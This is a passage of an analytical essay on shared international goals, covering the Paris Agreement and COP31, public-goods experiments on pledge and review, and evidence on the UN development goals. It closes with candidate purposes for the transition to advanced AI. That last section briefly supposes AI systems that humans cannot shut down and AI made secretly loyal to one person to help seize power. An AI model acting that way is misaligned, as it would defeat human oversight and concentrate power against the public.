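| keep current policies | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| meet their unconditional pledges | 2.8°C | 2.5°C | 2.7°C |
| meet all their pledges | 2.6°C | 2.3°C | 2.6°C |

Projected warming has risen from the 2025 range of 2.3–2.5°C for two reasons, which UNEP gives in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The 2025 figures still counted the pledge of the United States, which had already given notice that it would leave the Agreement, and researchers have since revised their estimates of past emissions upward. The rise therefore doesn't show that countries weakened their pledges during the following year. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had warned that the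 American exit would cancel about 0.1 degrees of the improvement from 2024 to 2025. That improvement was also partly an artifact of new methods, which accounted for 0.1 degrees of it.

### The American withdrawal

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had also left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. The treaty lets any country leave and rejoin without penalty. According to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026), the Trump administration argues that the international system puts unfair burdens on Americans. In a statement included in the 2026 UN report, the US government says it does not endorse the analysis.

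After the United States, the country furthest from meeting its pledge, withdrew that pledge, UNEP replaced it in its totals with a projection based on current American policies. This narrowed the measured gap between the world's pledges and policies, although countries had made little overall progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. The change in US policy added about 0.9 billion tonnes to projected global emissions in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035, according to Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026). The 2035 increase is less than 3 percent of global emissions in 2025. Because emissions add up across countries, others could in principle compensate, unlike in a weakest-link problem. But they would have to make extra cuts to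 offset a country that has stopped trying, and their voters may object.

### How much of the improvement Paris caused

When governments adopted the Agreement, projected warming by 2100 was 3 to 3.5°C. The current projection is 2.8°C, which is 0.2 to 0.7 degrees lower. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, UNEP credits the Agreement with a "pivotal" role in lowering the projections.

Critics think the old projections were too pessimistic. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, which argues against pledge and review, points out that China accounted for 89 percent of the increase in world coal use from 1990 to 2011. Scientists projected that this trend would continue. But China had severe smog, and by 2014 its coal use had almost stopped growing. On this account, China pledged a change that was already happening for domestic reasons.

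Solar capacity grew seven times as fast as UNEP projected in its 2015 scenarios. German subsidies and Chinese factories had started much of the fall in panel prices well before 2015, though national pledges may have enlarged the market afterward.

UNEP has firmer evidence that climate policies work. In more than 220 policy evaluations, electricity-sector policies reduced emissions by an average of 9 percent compared with what would have happened otherwise, and carbon taxes and trading schemes reduced them by 5 to 13 percent. To credit the Agreement, one would also have to show that governments adopted such policies because of it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, pointed out that nobody will ever observe what emissions would have been without the Agreement. It probably deserves some credit, since it gave every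 government a number to defend and a date for defending it, but its share of the credit could be anywhere from small to substantial.

The improvement has also nearly stopped. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that makes its own projections, saw "little to no measurable progress" in 2025 for the fourth year in a row, according to Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate* (2025).

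### From staying below 1.5°C to returning to it

For years, officials and campaigners took the 1.5°C goal to mean that warming should never exceed that level, or should exceed it by only about 0.1°C. After the 2025 report, UNEP still said that the world could "Technically, yes" stay below 1.5°C, but called the odds slim. UNEP abandoned this position in 2026. Its head, Inger Andersen, told journalists that 1.5°C was still the goal but that the world now had to approach it "from above" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

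The new reading is that warming will exceed 1.5°C, which is called overshoot, and should return to it by 2100. In UNEP's "lowest possible" overshoot scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C or lower by 2100. This would require removing from the air and permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly eight years of global emissions at the 2024 rate. UNEP is unsure that anyone can do this at such a scale.

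This reinterprets the goal without changing its text, which is possible because Article 2 has no date. The reinterpretation also has a practical justification, because a ceiling no longer helps anyone choose between policies once warming has passed it, whereas a goal of returning below it soon still favors a lower and shorter peak.

But the new reading is easier on governments now in office. In the 2025 report, the gap in 2035 would have been 25 billion tonnes under the old scenario, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020. It is 16 billion under the new scenario, which assumes cuts from 2025. UNEP had good reason to drop a path that nobody can follow any more, but the change reduced the measured gap by 9 billion tonnes without any country promising to do more.

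The lowest possible overshoot may rise again by 2030, because every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level add about 0.1 degrees to peak warming. If the standard is adjusted for past failures, it no longer shows how large they were unless someone reports the old baseline alongside it, as UNEP did this time. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticizes UNEP's earlier overshoot report, from September, for barely mentioning a phase-out of fossil fuels.

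### Deadlock in Antalya

COP31, the 31st annual conference of governments that belong to the UN climate convention, was held in Antalya, Türkiye, and ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. It ended without a cover decision, the overarching text that sets out a conference's political agreements. Türkiye and Australia, which led the negotiations, had proposed one called the Antalya Pact.

COP31's final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that temperatures would exceed it, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. It promoted carbon capture but left out the transition away from fossil fuels that governments had agreed on in Dubai. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) lists the European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands among those that objected. Because the conference decides by consensus,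 their objections were enough to block the draft. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia*, Saudi Arabia and other countries that depend on fossil fuels wanted to keep flexibility in how they reduce emissions.

The fossil fuel dispute was about how to reach the temperature goal. Saudi Arabia made the usual argument for discretion, that each country knows its own economy. The other side could reply that fossil fuels cause most of the warming, so a country that insists on being free to keep burning them may not accept the goal. The same dispute arises whenever an intent leaves the method open and only a few methods could work. Countries at the conference also disagreed about money, since poorer countries wanted a clear baseline for the promised tripling of funds for adapting to climate change.

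The Agreement's cycle of pledges, reports and stocktakes does not need a cover decision, so it continues. Governments reached some narrower decisions in Antalya, and more than 90 countries signed a voluntary pledge on electrification, according to Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes*. But governments issued no joint statement on what the 1.5°C goal now requires, which leaves UNEP and individual governments to interpret it.

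### Does a shared limit change what people do?

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested the logic of such agreements in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asking whether a dangerous threshold makes people cooperate. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten to play for real money. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15.

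Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. For others it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerized wheel picked the number after they had contributed. Two more versions varied the loss between €10 and €20, one with a known threshold and one without. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
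| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups with an uncertain threshold set higher targets than groups with a known one, but contributed about half as much. The players' incentives explain the lower contributions. If the threshold is known to be 150 and nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth player can spend €6 to give the last 15 chips or hold back and lose €15. When the threshold is uncertain, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by just one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to her, and with the €0.05 return she gains €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs her €1. The group as a whole would gain €2 from the same chip.

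Climate negotiators are closer to the groups with an uncertain threshold. Scientists know that each fraction of a degree raises the risk of melting ice sheets and dying reefs, but they cannot name a temperature at which disaster begins. Writing 1.5°C into a treaty does not remove that uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later discussion of such experiments, suggests that an uncertain threshold is still better than none. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation survives a little uncertainty but breaks down once the uncertainty passes a critical size.

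### Does review help?

The 2016 experiment added peer review. Its 195 students played in groups of five, and each student had 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. A group that gave 50 chips or fewer was certain to suffer a catastrophe that cost every member €20. Above 50, the risk fell steadily to zero at 100, the most a group could give. Players chose a group target, made individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages.

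In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 to 6, as German schools do, and everyone saw the average grades. Depending on the version, players gave grades after the pledges, between the two contributions, or after both contributions. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

In all four versions, the average pledge was below the target and the average contribution was below the pledge. Review mainly raised targets and pledges. Only grading at the end seemed to affect contributions, which were 19 percent higher than without review, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The average risk of catastrophe was 84 percent without review and 62 percent with grading at the end.

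Barrett and Dannenberg also found that players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot gave a lot only some of the time. When players graded before anyone had contributed, they gave good grades for high pledges. Once they could see contributions, they graded on those, and at the end they marked down people who had pledged a lot but given less.

The 11 groups that did well had almost no free riders, meaning players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six worst groups averaged 1.66 free riders each. One or two free riders nearly always spoiled the result, partly because the other players noticed and cut their own second contribution.

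The experiment may understate the effect of review, because each group played only one real game, while countries meet every year and care about their reputations in other matters. In other ways, its conditions were too favorable. Players saw exactly what everyone else gave, in identical chips, whereas real pledges come in different units. Each group also had only five players, and free riding generally gets more tempting in larger groups.

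### A common commitment instead

Some critics would replace separate pledges with one commitment that every country makes on condition that the others do too. In 2015, the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft and the physicist David MacKay used the slogan "I will if you will" to propose a common minimum price on carbon, with money for poorer countries to make it acceptable.

A simple model shows the appeal of a single binding target. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting emissions by q units costs a country q²/2, and each unit that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country. A country that sets its own pledge stops when the cost of the next unit, which is about q, equals its own benefit of 1, so each country cuts 1 unit. If the countries instead vote on one target that all of them must meet, raising it by one unit produces ten units of cuts, worth 10 to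 each country. Each country, still voting in its own interest, therefore votes for 10 units, and the net gain per country rises from 9.5 to 50.

The commitment still needs enforcement. If nine countries cut 10 units and the tenth goes back to cutting 1, the tenth saves 49.5 in costs and loses only 9 in benefits. Real countries also differ in wealth and in how much they fear warming, so the common price they could all accept might be low.

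Defenders of Paris reply that a weak agreement with nearly every country in it is better than a strong one that leaves out major emitters. Kyoto set no target for China, and the United States never ratified it. Defenders also expect governments to learn by measuring their emissions and trying out policies, which they must do to write a pledge and report on it. As clean technology gets cheaper, each new pledge should also cost less. There is better evidence that the technology is getting cheaper than that pledges are getting stronger. Mexico was the only G20 country to strengthen its 2030 target in its latest plan.

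Barrett and Dannenberg take a position between the two sides. They found no evidence that review harms cooperation and would keep it, but would add separate agreements on particular gases and technologies that countries have reason to join once others do. Trade penalties can also give countries a reason to join, and they worked in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. But in a further experiment, reported in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), Barrett and Dannenberg found that linking trade to a common goal sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how much the players stood to gain from trade compared with the goal. A country with much trade to lose may give in to the threat of penalties, but a large economy can retaliate, and the largest one has just left the Paris Agreement.

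## The Millennium and Sustainable Development Goals

The United Nations development goals impose no legally binding duties on governments, unlike the Paris Agreement, which obliges them to submit pledges and reports. Political scientists use the term "governing through goals" for this approach of steering states by agreed goals and indicators, without binding rules on how they behave.

Supporters expect other pressures to take the place of enforcement. Suppose governments agree to cut deaths among children under five by two-thirds. The goal draws attention to those deaths, and donors who want visible results have a reason to pay for vaccines. Statistical offices start counting the deaths properly. A health minister may then learn that a poorer neighboring country is doing better, and her own voters may ask why. The OECD, a forum of mostly rich countries, similarly thinks that linking national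 budgets to the goals can help parliaments and campaigners hold governments to account and make countries easier to compare. But a goal has no effect if no donor, journalist or opposition politician takes it up.

### Eight goals, then seventeen

In September 2000, 147 presidents, prime ministers and monarchs adopted the Millennium Declaration (Clemens, Moss and Kenny, *The Millennium Development Goals, Aid Targets, And The Costs Of Over-Expectations*). Officials from the UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD then condensed parts of it into eight goals, borrowing from a list that donor countries had drawn up in 1996. Most of the goals had a numerical target and a deadline of 2015. For example, countries were to halve the share of people in extreme poverty and cut maternal deaths by three-quarters.

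The drafting was quick and mostly private. Mark Malloch-Brown, who ran the UN Development Programme, later recalled that the list had already gone to the printers when he passed the head of the UN's environment programme in a corridor and realized that he and his colleagues had forgotten the environment. Seven of the goals were mainly for developing countries. The eighth was for rich countries to help with aid, trade and debt, but it had no comparable numerical targets.

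Governments negotiated the successor list themselves, in more than a year of open sessions where scientists, companies and campaigners also lobbied. In 2015 they adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) with 169 targets, most with a 2030 deadline. The goals apply to both rich and poor countries, and each government decides how to adapt them to its own circumstances. Governments can report on their progress at a yearly UN forum, but they write the reports themselves, and the forum cannot reject them.

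### What would have happened anyway

Officials measured progress on the Millennium Goals from 1990, a decade before the Declaration. A country improving at a steady pace to meet its target by 2015 would therefore have been two-fifths of the way there when the Declaration was adopted. The world halved extreme poverty ahead of the deadline, but much of the early progress came from China, which began its economic reforms in 1978.

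A better test is to compare the speed of progress before and after the goals. In *Change of Pace*, McArthur and Rasmussen (2017) calculated each country's rate of progress before the goals, projected it forward to 2015, and compared the projection with what happened. The paper discloses that McArthur had managed the UN project that drew up an action plan for the goals.

An invented country shows how the method works. It has a million births a year, and in 2000, 100 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five. If that rate had been falling by 2 percent a year and then fell by 4 percent a year, about 182,000 fewer children would die over the next 15 years than if the old trend had continued. But the decline may already have sped up in the late 1990s. If the rate was already falling by 3 percent a year before 2000, the estimate drops to about 87,000.

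McArthur and Rasmussen therefore used two baselines where they had the data. One was the whole of the 1990s, and the other was 1996 to 2001, which leaves out the unusually slow years after the Cold War and is usually harder to beat.

| Deaths | Additional lives saved by 2015 (millions) | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children under five | 8.8–17.3 | Each country's earlier trend |
| HIV/AIDS | 8.7 | No antiretroviral treatment |
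| Tuberculosis | 3.1 | Deaths staying at their 2001 level |
| Mothers | 0.4–0.6 | Each country's earlier trend |
| Total | 21.0–29.7 | |

About two-thirds of these lives were in sub-Saharan Africa and only about a fifth in China and India, so the acceleration was not limited to those two countries. The version published in the journal *World Development*, also called *Change of pace*, gives a total of 20.9 to 30.3 million. Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* attributes the differences between the two versions to official data released in 2017.

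The total mixes different kinds of comparison. Only the figures for child and maternal deaths are measured against an earlier trend. The HIV figure counts every death that treatment prevented, as if nobody would have been treated without the goals. Yet in 2000 Brazil, Mexico and five other Latin American countries were already treating more than 5 percent of infected people, and other countries would surely have followed to some extent. The child and maternal figures, which come to 9.2 to 17.9 million, are a more reliable guide to how much progress sped up.

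On several other indicators, progress did not speed up. The shares of people in developing countries with access to improved drinking water and to sanitation each rose by about 0.7 percentage points a year both before and after 2000. Progress on each sped up by about 0.1 points a year in low-income countries but slowed slightly in middle-income countries. Hunger fell faster in the average country after 2000 but more slowly in some of the most populous ones, so 100 to 169 million more people were undernourished in 2015 than earlier trends implied. Only 37 of 150 countries expanded their forests faster than before, most of them only slightly, although the overall rate of forest loss slowed.

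We can learn little about whether a target helped from whether the world met it. The world easily halved the share of people without access to drinking water, which the UN celebrated as an early success, but it would have done so even at the pace before the goals. Child deaths fell by about half, short of the promised two-thirds, yet the annual rate of decline rose by at least one percentage point in 42 of 65 low-income countries.

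Before-and-after comparisons have their own bias, because progress tends to slow as a country approaches universal coverage. A country that goes from 60 to 90 percent of people with clean water in one decade can add at most ten points in the next. *Achieving the Millennium Development Goals* proposes another before-and-after method that corrects for this. McArthur and Rasmussen made a smaller adjustment. They left out countries that had almost reached the limit by 2000, and for countries that reached it later, they counted progress only up to that point.

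None of this shows that the goals caused the acceleration, and McArthur and Rasmussen don't claim that it does. In poor countries, child and maternal mortality began falling faster in the late 1990s. In 2013 Howard Friedman looked for turning points in 19 indicators and found an improvement after 2000 only in debt relief. McArthur and Rasmussen reply that the date of the turning point matters less than the faster pace that followed it. They are right that the faster pace needs explaining, but the goals can't explain a change that began before them, though they may at most have helped sustain it.

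Economic growth is another possible cause, since many African economies grew much faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. McArthur and Rasmussen ask why the same growth would have sped up progress on child deaths and schooling but not on water. Their question is fair, but growth might well have uneven effects, because a family with a little more money can pay school fees but can't build a water system.

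### Health money and narrow numbers

Defenders of the Millennium Goals, such as the economist Jeffrey Sachs, have argued that countable targets helped raise money for health. AIDS treatment is the most impressive example. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria paid out its first grants in 2003, and the United States launched a large treatment program that year. By 2015 well over 15 million people in developing countries were receiving treatment, more than ten times as many as in 2005. AIDS deaths in Africa fell by half over that decade.

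The original Millennium goal for HIV was only to halt and begin to reverse its spread, and it set no target for treatment. Governments added a target of "universal access" to treatment in 2005, after new programs had begun to show that large-scale treatment was possible. At first this meant about 6 million people, because doctors reserved the drugs for patients with badly weakened immune systems. In 2011 a new UN target raised the number to 15 million, and by 2015 doctors recommended treatment for everyone infected, about 35 million people. Falling drug prices and activist campaigns also contributed to this expansion. The goal gave donors a common cause, but the clinics' success influenced the target at least as much as the target influenced their work.

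Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, a development economist who had directed the UN's Human Development Reports, thought that the Millennium Goals' numerical targets had displaced broader aims. With the human rights scholar Alicia Ely Yamin, she led a set of case studies called "The Power of Numbers". At a 1994 conference in Cairo, governments had agreed on a wide program of reproductive health and rights. The original Millennium Goals reduced this program mainly to lowering maternal deaths, and universal access to reproductive health became a target only later. The goals also narrowed a broad program for women's equality largely to getting equal numbers of girls and boys in school.

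Fukuda-Parr's criticism goes further than Goodhart's law, because an accurate number can still lead people to forget what it stood for. If 39 percent of girls and 40 percent of boys attend primary school, the ratio is about 0.98 and the country passes the UN's test of equality, even though most girls and boys are out of school. McArthur and Rasmussen, who used this measure, call it a "very narrow metric". They also note that finishing primary school doesn't show how much a child has learned.

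Fukuda-Parr acknowledged some improvement while the goals were in place. In 2013 she and two colleagues examined 25 indicators and found that progress had sped up in most of the least developed countries on 13 of them, and in most African countries on 16. Both sides can be right, because money for maternal health may save many women while programs on contraception or violence lose funding. To settle the matter, someone would have to show whether the broader programs would have received the money without the goals.

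### What governments did with the longer list

The SDGs partly answered such complaints by covering inequality, justice, cities and many other subjects that the Millennium Goals had neglected. To assess the SDGs' effects, the political scientist Frank Biermann and a large team reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for changes in how people talk about policy ("discursive" effects) and in laws, policies and institutions.

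They found that the goals had mostly changed what governments said. Governments cited the goals in policy documents, and 176 countries had presented reviews of their progress at the UN. Some had set up new coordinating bodies or made a ministry responsible for the goals. But apart from some local cases, there was little evidence that the goals had led governments to pass stricter laws or move money. Cities were often more active than national governments, and in several countries campaigners used the goals to press their governments to keep their promises.

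Many of the underlying studies assumed that if a policy came to match the goals after 2015, the goals were the reason. This assumption should exaggerate the goals' influence, which makes the finding of little effect more convincing. However, the review relied mostly on English-language journal articles, had little data on the poorest countries, and ended before researchers could study the later years of the goals.

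Biermann and his colleagues also found that governments tended to act on the goals that suited policies they already had. In 2014, a year before the SDGs existed, Paraguay adopted its national development plan for 2030, and it never merged the plan with the goals. It worked on the goals mainly with agribusiness companies and gave civil society groups no meaningful part. Four years after the SDGs, South Africa adopted an energy plan under which coal would still supply 59 percent of its electricity in 2030. More generally, rich and poor countries both favored the social and economic goals over the environmental ones, in line with their long-standing policies.

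A long list of targets makes selective reporting easy. If a third of the targets would improve anyway, a government can report good news on about 56 of the 169 without changing anything it does. It does not have to lie, and it may not notice that it is choosing which targets to report. The negotiators deliberately gave governments this choice, because governments with different priorities would not otherwise have agreed on one list.

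Newer evidence on budgets is thin but points the same way. *Local public finances and the SDGs* (2026) describes a European city that treats its carbon emissions as a scarce resource in its budget. Even there, the SDGs appear mainly in strategies and reports, and monitoring them rarely leads to binding financial choices. The European Commission's *EU budget and Sustainable Development Goals* counts 49 of the EU's 53 spending programs as contributing to at least one goal in 2025. But the 17 goals cover almost everything a government does, so almost any program would contribute to at least one. A better test would be which programs grew or shrank because of the goals.

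*Government Efforts to Implement the SDGs* (2026), by SDSN, a research network that promotes the goals, draws on an expert survey covering 64 countries and the European Union. It tracks official speeches, strategies, budgets, audits and coordinating bodies. The survey can show how many governments mention the goals in their budgets, but showing that spending changed would require comparing those budgets with earlier ones, or with those of otherwise similar countries that took less interest in the goals. Later tests of the goals' effect on national laws are even harder to find.

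### The count in 2026

Four years before the deadline, the UN has enough data to judge 139 of the 169 targets. The United Nations, in *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, divides them as follows:

| Progress since 2015 | Share of the 139 targets |
| --- | --- |
| On track or already met | 15% |
| Moderate | 21% |
| Marginal | 32% |
| None | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

The previous year's count was similar. VOV World's *Five years to go, UN sounds alarm on SDG progress* (2025) reported that 35 percent of targets were on track or making moderate progress and 18 percent were moving backward. Differences this small may come from new data rather than actual changes in progress.

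The UN's press release for the 2026 report is titled *For over a decade, the Sustainable Development Goals have delivered results*. It lists real gains, such as nearly a billion more people with safely managed drinking water, but does not compare them with what would have happened without the goals. Internet use rose from 40 to 74 percent of the world's population, but phone companies had enough reason to sell connections even without the goals.

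The goals' clearest contribution may be to statistics. In 2016 the UN's database covered 115 indicators, and nearly 40 percent of the planned indicators had no internationally agreed method. By 2026 the database covered 233 indicators, all with an agreed method. Because this work followed directly from the decision to track the goals, their effect on statistics is much easier to see than their effect on poverty or health. But fewer than a third of the indicators on gender equality, cities, climate, and peace and justice have enough data to show a trend. Without trends, governments cannot compare themselves with their neighbors, and that comparison was supposed to be one of the main pressures on them.

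### Number, clarity and ownership

Child mortality in developing countries fell by about 3 percent a year between 1990 and 2015. Worldwide, it fell by only about 1.5 percent a year between 2015 and 2024, based on the 13 percent decline reported in the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026). This difference seems to fit the view that eight clear goals worked and 169 negotiated targets did not, but it does not prove it.

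But the SDGs also set a clear target for child mortality of no more than 25 deaths per 1,000 births by 2030, so a vaguer goal can't explain the slowdown. The longer list of goals may have drawn attention and money away from children's health, or poor countries may have already made the cheapest improvements. The periods also differed in ways unrelated to the goals. Extreme poverty was falling steadily until the pandemic pushed it up in 2020, and conflicts then grew worse. Foreign aid fell by a record 23.1 percent in 2025, but that was too late to explain the earlier years.

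The studies also measure different things. McArthur and Rasmussen counted deaths and school completions, while Biermann's team looked for changes in politics. An equally large review of laws and budgets in the Millennium Goal years might also have found mostly changes in rhetoric.

Comparing the Millennium Goals with one another avoids some of these problems, because they shared the same years and drafters. Child deaths, hunger, water and sanitation all had clear numerical targets. Progress on child deaths and hunger sped up markedly in most low-income countries with data, but progress on water and sanitation did so in fewer than one in five. McArthur and Rasmussen point to institutions as a possible explanation. Health gained new international funds, private donors and an active research community, and they ask whether any institution had the same responsibility for sanitation or hunger.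 This explanation fits hunger less well, because progress on it also sped up in many poor countries. But the results for water and sanitation suggest that a clear target is unlikely to produce money or a workable method by itself, though it may help an organization that already has both.

The effect of ownership is harder to judge. Governments wrote the SDGs themselves and still support them in principle. IISD's *SDSN Report Confirms Strong Global Commitment to SDGs Despite Headwinds* (2026) reports that more than 170 of the 193 UN members backed resolutions referring to sustainable development in 2025. It also gives a projection that the world will meet only 16 percent of the targets by 2030. Voting for such a resolution commits a government to very little, particularly when it can choose afterward which goals to pursue. Poor countries had much less say over the Millennium Goals, yet many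 of them made their fastest progress in those years, often on health problems where donors paid much of the cost.

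## Candidate minimal intents for the transition to advanced AI

Governments agreed on the Sustainable Development Goals partly because each could choose which ones to pursue. Anyone who drafts a shared purpose for advanced AI will also be tempted to require little, since rivals will most readily sign whatever commits them to the least. Philosophers, campaigners, companies and governments have already proposed at least eight purposes that could serve as a minimal intent, though few of them intended that use.

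### Five tests

The record of armies, companies and the UN suggests five tests for such an intent.

1. It decides between real options. Someone with two courses of action open to them can tell which one serves it better.
2. People can observe its failure, preferably while they can still do something about it.
3. It survives surprises. Grant's sentence about Johnston's army still made sense when McPherson's divisions failed to arrive.
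4. Rivals could accept it without first conceding the contest between them.
5. It does not smuggle in a route, by settling a dispute about methods under cover of stating a purpose.

An intent that rules out more routes will usually guide more decisions, but somebody may prefer a route it rules out. So no candidate is likely to pass every test.

### What to prevent

The simplest candidate is to avoid human extinction and any irreversible loss of control over AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence letter saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The letter didn't mention loss of control, but many people who worry about extinction also want to avoid that, because humanity could survive and still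 lose the ability to correct or switch off AI systems.

Another candidate is to prevent any person or group from using AI to seize power. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. AI systems that did the same work might not refuse, and a developer could secretly make them loyal to one person. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, has sketched a broader version in which anyone building superintelligence should distribute power, keep options open and ensure that others can reverse their actions.

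In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, also a nonprofit, published a more specific demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than 70,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in the institute's own polling 64 percent agreed and 5 percent favored the status quo.

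A month before the Statement, more than 200 public figures had backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its organizers, Segerie's center and The Future Society, define red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples include giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons and developing a system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. The campaign asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but does not endorse any particular ones.

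### What to reach

Other candidates describe an end state. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He wants humanity to reach existential security, where that risk "is low and stays low". According to *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes him at length, this requires getting through the immediate dangers and building lasting safeguards against later ones.

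Ord's arithmetic shows why the lasting safeguards matter. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a century, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. If it began at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every century, the risks would add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 percent, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be slightly above 90 percent. A constant risk would also be acceptable if it were small enough. According to the forum post, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year comes to about 1 percent over a trillion years.

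Ord proposes that once humanity reaches security, it should take time to work out what kind of future is best. He calls this the long reflection. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has promoted this idea with him, now prefers a more general goal called viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one form viatopia might take. MacAskill compares aiming for viatopia to a teenager getting a good education before knowing what to do in life.

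MacAskill proposes viatopia as a guiding goal for the transition to superintelligence. He lists things a society would want whatever it was aiming for, such as scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He also wants to keep a wide variety of futures possible, and to arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. He rejects designing an ideal society and aiming for it, because earlier utopias look dystopian today. He also prefers viatopia to solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up for medicine or slow it down for safety.

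The broadest end state is that AI should benefit all humanity, which is roughly OpenAI's mission.

### Who should win

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) starts from the premise that countries are in a race to develop AI. In the foreword, President Trump writes that national security requires the country to gain and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". His advisers compare this with the space race and call the plan a "roadmap to victory". The comparison is loose because the space race had a finish that everyone could see, while a goal of maintaining dominance has no end point.

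The plan includes research on controlling AI systems and calls for monitoring unforeseen risks, but its first goal is for a particular side to win, and its other purposes are secondary.

### Proposals since then

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than the Statement by proposing an outright ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and other advanced AI would be paused until a new federal agency had rules in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

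A week later Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement sets up four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

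In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. That month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to set up a framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common safety measures and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Guterres wanted it by the following year, so governments were still a long way from the enforceable red lines campaigners had hoped to have by the end of 2026.

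None of these proposals adds a new kind of purpose. The bill and the military agreement are prohibitions, and the accord and Guterres's framework consist mostly of ways to check on developers.

### The candidates compared

The entries below are judgments, and several are open to dispute.

| Intent | Kind | Decides | Failure visible | Survives surprises | Rivals could accept | No smuggled route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
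| Avoid extinction and loss of control | Prohibition | Partly | Too late | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent a seizure of power | Prohibition | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| No superintelligence until conditions hold | Prohibition | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Never cross listed lines | Prohibition | Once listed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Existential security | End state | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
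| Viatopia | End state | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Benefit all humanity | End state | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American leadership | Names a winner | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

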